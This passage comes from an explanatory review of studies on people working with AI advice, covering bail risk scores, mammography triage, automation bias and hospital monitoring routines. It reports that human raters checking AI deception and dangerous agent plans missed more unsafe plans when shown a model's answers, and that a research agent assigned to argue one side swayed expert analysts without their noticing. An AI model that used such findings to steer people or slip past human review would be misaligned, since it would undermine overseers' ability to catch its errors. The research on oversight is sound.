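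The researchers' actual limits also allow for chance and use more of the data. For new violent crimes, these limits favored the judge even if a mistaken release was nearly three times as bad as an unnecessary bail decision. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The score may have had little to add because its nine facts leave out most of what a judge learns about a case.

This way of scoring treats bail as correct whenever the person would have offended if released, even if bail wouldn't have prevented the crime. Imai and colleagues therefore group defendants by what they would do under each decision. Some would offend either way, and some would not offend at all. Others would offend only if released, and the rest only if given bail, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A court can then rate how bad each decision would be for each group.

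To apply this, the researchers need to know how defendants behave both with and without bail, and randomizing the score isn't enough to establish that. They also have to assume that, among defendants with the same information on file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the defendant would behave. This assumption is more believable than usual in Utah, because judges there made their first decision from documents alone, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those documents. But they had to use a language model to turn the police's written accounts into data, and the data could omit something that influenced the judge.

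The Utah trial covered 9,855 cases. Judges were much harsher than the score, the reverse of Dane County. They set cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and 46.1% with it. The share of defendants they released rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad a court considers unnecessary bail compared with crimes by people it releases. The two trials show that a court can't assume another state's result will apply to it, even for the same score, because judges and local formulas differ.

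Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine* that, across the literature, AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Why the Swedish design worked

AI help can improve a decision only if the AI has useful information that the person lacks, and if that information affects the decision. The risk score in Dane County probably didn't provide such information. The chest X-ray model, GPT-4 and the chatbots did have it, at least on the researchers' tests, but much of it was lost when people had to ask for it, interpret it and combine it with what they already believed.

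The Swedish screening program depended less on any of that, because the AI received every scan directly and nobody had to ask it a question. Its score determined how many radiologists would read the scan. The X-ray researchers calculated a similar division of work between AI and people, and the fact-checking experiment confirmed in a randomized test that such a division helps. These studies involved different tasks and different people, so the Swedish result is less likely to be a fluke of one hospital system.

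Screening also suits this kind of sorting unusually well. Radiologists find cancer in about five or six of every 1,000 women, so the AI can identify a large group in which a second reading would rarely change anything. In an emergency department where half the patients with chest pain are seriously ill, far fewer cases could safely get less attention. The screening program also started with two readers per scan, so it could give one up. A hospital with one reader per scan can save time this way only by letting the AI decide some scans alone, without the human check that protected the Swedish women.

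The designs differ in what they show the radiologist. In the chest X-ray experiment, most of the films left to radiologists were better read without the AI's probability, but the Swedish radiologists saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. A mark may be more useful than a probability because a radiologist can examine the marked spot and judge for herself. A trial that used the same sorting for everyone and randomized only the marks would show whether the marks help.

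## Checking that people still catch errors in use

A hospital that has radiologists review an AI's output needs to know whether they still catch its mistakes. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because it can stay the same while they catch fewer. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of every 1,000 films. When the system starts, radiologists decide correctly on 96% of those 900 and on 60% of the 100 where the AI is wrong, so they get 924 films right. A year later, they decide correctly on 99% of the films the AI gets right and 33% of those it gets wrong. They still get 924 right, but they now miss 67 of the AI's errors instead of 40.

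If a is the AI's accuracy, then

change in overall accuracy = a × (change where the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (change where the AI is wrong).

As the AI improves, average accuracy becomes a worse measure of how well people catch its errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a gain of 3 points on the cases it gets right cancels a loss of 27 points on the cases it gets wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, a gain of 1 point cancels a loss of 99.

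If every error were equally bad, the hospital would be no worse off. But suppose the AI's errors are missed fractures, the radiologists' wrong rejections are false alarms, and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. Harm then rises from 116 units (40 × 2 + 36) to 143 (67 × 2 + 9) while accuracy stays the same.

### Fewer corrections behind a steady average

Something similar happened in a study of people who supervise AI systems. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI model was being deceptive or whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

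In one condition, raters worked unaided. In another, they saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order, each with a short rationale. The following results per 1,000 questions are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Group right where Sonnet is right (653 questions) | Group right where Sonnet is wrong (347 questions) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 498 | 127 | 625 |
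| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the cases Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and only 20.6% with it.

A second form of help had the same weakness. Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

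The AI errors counted in these figures come from answers the raters never saw. Shi and colleagues had each model answer the questions separately, and for two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. A drop therefore doesn't always mean that someone accepted a mistake they were shown. The researchers also ran the conditions as separate studies without documented random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Still, everyone faced the same questions, and the pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

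Other details suggest that raters did miss errors in the candidates they saw. In the deception task, the candidate Sonnet ranked first was sometimes wrong while another on its list was right. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with a more convincing rationale, or the question was misleading for both people and the model.

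The most worrying result for anyone who relies on human review is that groups with Sonnet's candidates recognized fewer of the detailed unsafe plans than unaided groups did (81.2% compared with 89.7%). The share of dangerous plans they missed therefore rose from about 10% to 19%, while their accuracy on safe plans improved.

Choosing afterwards between the person's answer and the AI's is not a reliable way to recover the lost corrections. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the unaided groups would give the right answer 78.0% of the time. But across 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Choosing afterwards also removes most of the benefit of assistance, because a system that already keeps the AI's answer where the AI is right gains nothing from a person who has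 learned to agree. Individual raters who saw Sonnet's candidates still lost 7.2 points on the AI's errors.

### When "I don't know" disappears

A radiologist who is unsure can ask for another scan or a colleague's opinion, so her willingness to admit doubt is part of what makes her a safeguard. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects that willingness. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention so that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

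In the second experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask AI for advice declined 3% of the time. Across the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants who weren't paid for accuracy rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

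The fourth experiment shows what participants answered instead of "don't know", and what changed when they earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

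The share of right answers dropped by 17 points, so the advice must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would have been right alone.

Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined more often, and gave more right answers. But most of the AI's effect remained. At those rates, six questions would cost the average participant about 36 cents with AI and 3 cents without. The results were similar in another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

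A hospital can't use these questions to judge whether AI advice does more good than harm, because the researchers selected questions on which the AI failed. People could behave the same way with an assistant that was right on nine questions in ten, and their accuracy could still rise. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

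Following the advice could have been sensible delegation, though the researchers also argue that it can't have been, since the advice was wrong. Participants didn't know that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI, and a person who expects it to be right about films has a reason to follow it. Three leading models that the researchers checked were often right on all but the hardest question. The experiments do show that when an AI fails without warning, the person using it becomes more certain and stops signaling doubt, so a colleague can't rely on her to say when she is unsure.

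### Following an agent where no answer is correct

Measuring over-reliance or under-reliance, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) does, requires knowing whether the person and the AI were right, but some decisions have no right answer. A data analyst choosing between two reasonable statistical methods can't over-rely on an AI in this sense, even if she lets it make every choice.

Such choices can change the result. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* describes 146 research teams that each estimated the effect of the same policy from the same data. The middle half of their first estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points, and some estimates fell far outside that range.

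*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, measured deference without relying on a correct answer. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment causes. Each worked with an AI agent on data from an invented farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end an advisory program for farms. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favored. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip.

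Since the coin was unrelated to the merits, analysts who made up their own minds would have matched the agent's side half the time, but they matched it 86% of the time. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the other one, so at least 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

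The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. But the four earlier choices largely determined the final recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the directions the agent was assigned to favor on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Interviewing the analysts would not have revealed this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

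KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, gives a likely reason. On 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side, and many analysts probably had no view yet. On 39% they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Taking a side first was only partial protection, since analysts who had done so still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

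It isn't obvious that any of this did harm. Both options were defensible, so no single analysis was worse for following the agent. The agent may even have improved the work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. (The coin flips settled only which way the agent leaned, so they don't by themselves show that the agent caused this difference.)

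Readers normally take a signature on a report to mean that an expert weighed the options. If many teams use the same agent, their judgments are less independent, and their agreement is weak evidence that they chose well, because they may all have adopted one model's preferences. KIberblick also reports that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A hospital that asks two doctors for separate opinions on a treatment should therefore find out whether both consulted the same model first.

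The trial has limits. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, which an ordinary assistant may do less consistently. They used one task with artificial data, recruited participants who were new to farming economics, and registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. These limits alone can't explain an effect of 72 points, but the effect could well be smaller among doctors working in their own specialty.

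### Effort, skill and new versions

All of these studies observed people for a short time. Over months, the people and the AI both change, and a check that worked at the start can stop working.

People may put in less effort as the AI gets better. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, mentioned earlier, 181 professional recruiters assessed résumés with help from AIs of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. The fact-checkers also spent less time on statements where the AI was confident. If a hospital upgrades to a model that makes fewer errors, its radiologists might therefore catch a smaller share of them.

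Agents that carry out whole tasks make it easier for people to skip the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. These results are only suggestive because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate. Still, they show why a manager shouldn't judge such work by how much gets done.

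People may also lose skill when they work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it matters most when the tool is unavailable or misses something, because the doctor must then rely on her own skill.

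A new version of the AI can cause problems even if it is more accurate, because people learn where a system tends to fail and an update can change where it fails. Bansal and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They measured an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right.

Suppose the old X-ray model makes 100 errors in 1,000 films, all on patients with recent surgery. Radiologists have learned to check those films and catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. The new model makes 60 errors, 20 on surgery films and 40 on films the old model read correctly. It still reads 860 of the old model's 900 correct films correctly, so its compatibility is 96%. But if radiologists still catch 80% of the errors on surgery films and only 20% of the others, they catch 24 and let 36 through, so patients are worse off until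 the radiologists learn the new pattern.

Bansal and colleagues proposed training the new model with an extra penalty for errors the old one didn't make, which can make it somewhat less accurate. The hospital could also tell radiologists which kinds of film the new model handles worse. That takes less work, and such warnings helped people in the woodpecker task, though not on the hardest hotel reviews.

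### A monitoring routine

To detect these changes, the hospital has to record from the start, for each film, the AI's output and version, the radiologist's final decision and, eventually, the diagnosis. It can then report separately, every month, how often radiologists are right when the AI is right and how often they are right when it is wrong. No experiment is needed to justify reporting both figures, because the arithmetic at the start of the section shows that a single average can hide the change.

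Getting the diagnosis can be hard because when the AI and the radiologist both clear a film, usually nobody looks again, so the errors they share stay out of the records. The hospital should have a panel re-read a random sample of films, including ones that looked easy and ones the AI decided alone. Shi and colleagues point out that a system that sends people only the uncertain cases may never show them the AI's confident mistakes.

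A comparison between two periods or groups is also fair only if both go through the same process. Differences in process nearly misled Shi and colleagues twice. In one set of questions, their unaided groups at first had about seven people per question and their assisted groups had three, which made unaided judgment look better than it was. In another, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers for being in the wrong format but almost none of the Gemini-assisted answers, and this difference alone produced most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help.

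If the hospital records the radiologist's opinion before she sees the AI's, it can distinguish errors she never noticed from right answers she gave up. Researchers also use such records to count how often people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They can do this even when there is no correct answer, although the analysts' trial suggests that people often have no opinion to record until someone asks. Asking takes time, and evidence is mixed on whether it improves decisions. The hospital could ask for a first opinion on a random tenth of films and use the answers as a measurement. The radiologist may be careless with her first opinion if she knows the AI's is coming, so the hospital would also need some sessions with the AI switched off to learn whether her unaided skill has changed.

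Natural errors may be too rare to give a timely warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one with Sonnet's candidate answers, from about 37% to 21%, the hospital would need roughly 120 AI errors from before the change and 120 from after. That means 1,200 films with known diagnoses in each period if the AI is wrong on one film in ten, or 6,000 if it is wrong on one in fifty.

Inserting cases with known answers is a faster way to check. The hospital can mix archived films that the model misread into the normal workload, with the radiologists' general consent and safeguards that keep the results out of any patient's record. *EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors this way to test experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If one AI rating in ten were wrong, only about a third of their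 flags would point to a real error. The experts changed their own rating in 21% of the cases with a planted error, so many of the errors they failed to flag did not change their ratings. A hospital should therefore record what radiologists decide as well as what they flag.

Planted cases may not reflect how well radiologists catch errors in ordinary work. Radiologists who know that the hospital plants errors may look harder, and cases drawn from an archive include only errors that someone eventually discovered. If the hospital plants too many errors, radiologists may also come to distrust a model that is nearly always right.

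Planted cases also let the hospital tell the radiologist the right answer at once instead of months later. The evidence that feedback helps is weaker than the evidence for separate scoring, since it comes mostly from comparing experiments that happened to include feedback with others that didn't. Randomized experiments support paying people for accuracy, but they tested only small sums and film trivia, and most of the problem remained.

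Before each model change, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same archived films and list those that only the new one gets wrong. These films show where radiologists' habits are out of date, and they make good planted cases for the first weeks. After the change, it has to measure the two accuracy figures again, along with the accuracy curve if it used one to divide the films. The case for this step rests on laboratory work and simple logic, and none of these studies tested the whole routine.

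The hospital's response to a falling figure should depend on the cause. If radiologists also do worse with the AI switched off, they need practice without it. If they do well alone but abandon correct answers after seeing the AI's, the display is more likely the cause, and it is worth trying one that shows the evidence without a verdict, which helped the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study. If they no longer have time to look, a better display won't help, and the hospital has to send them fewer films or stop counting their review as a safeguard.
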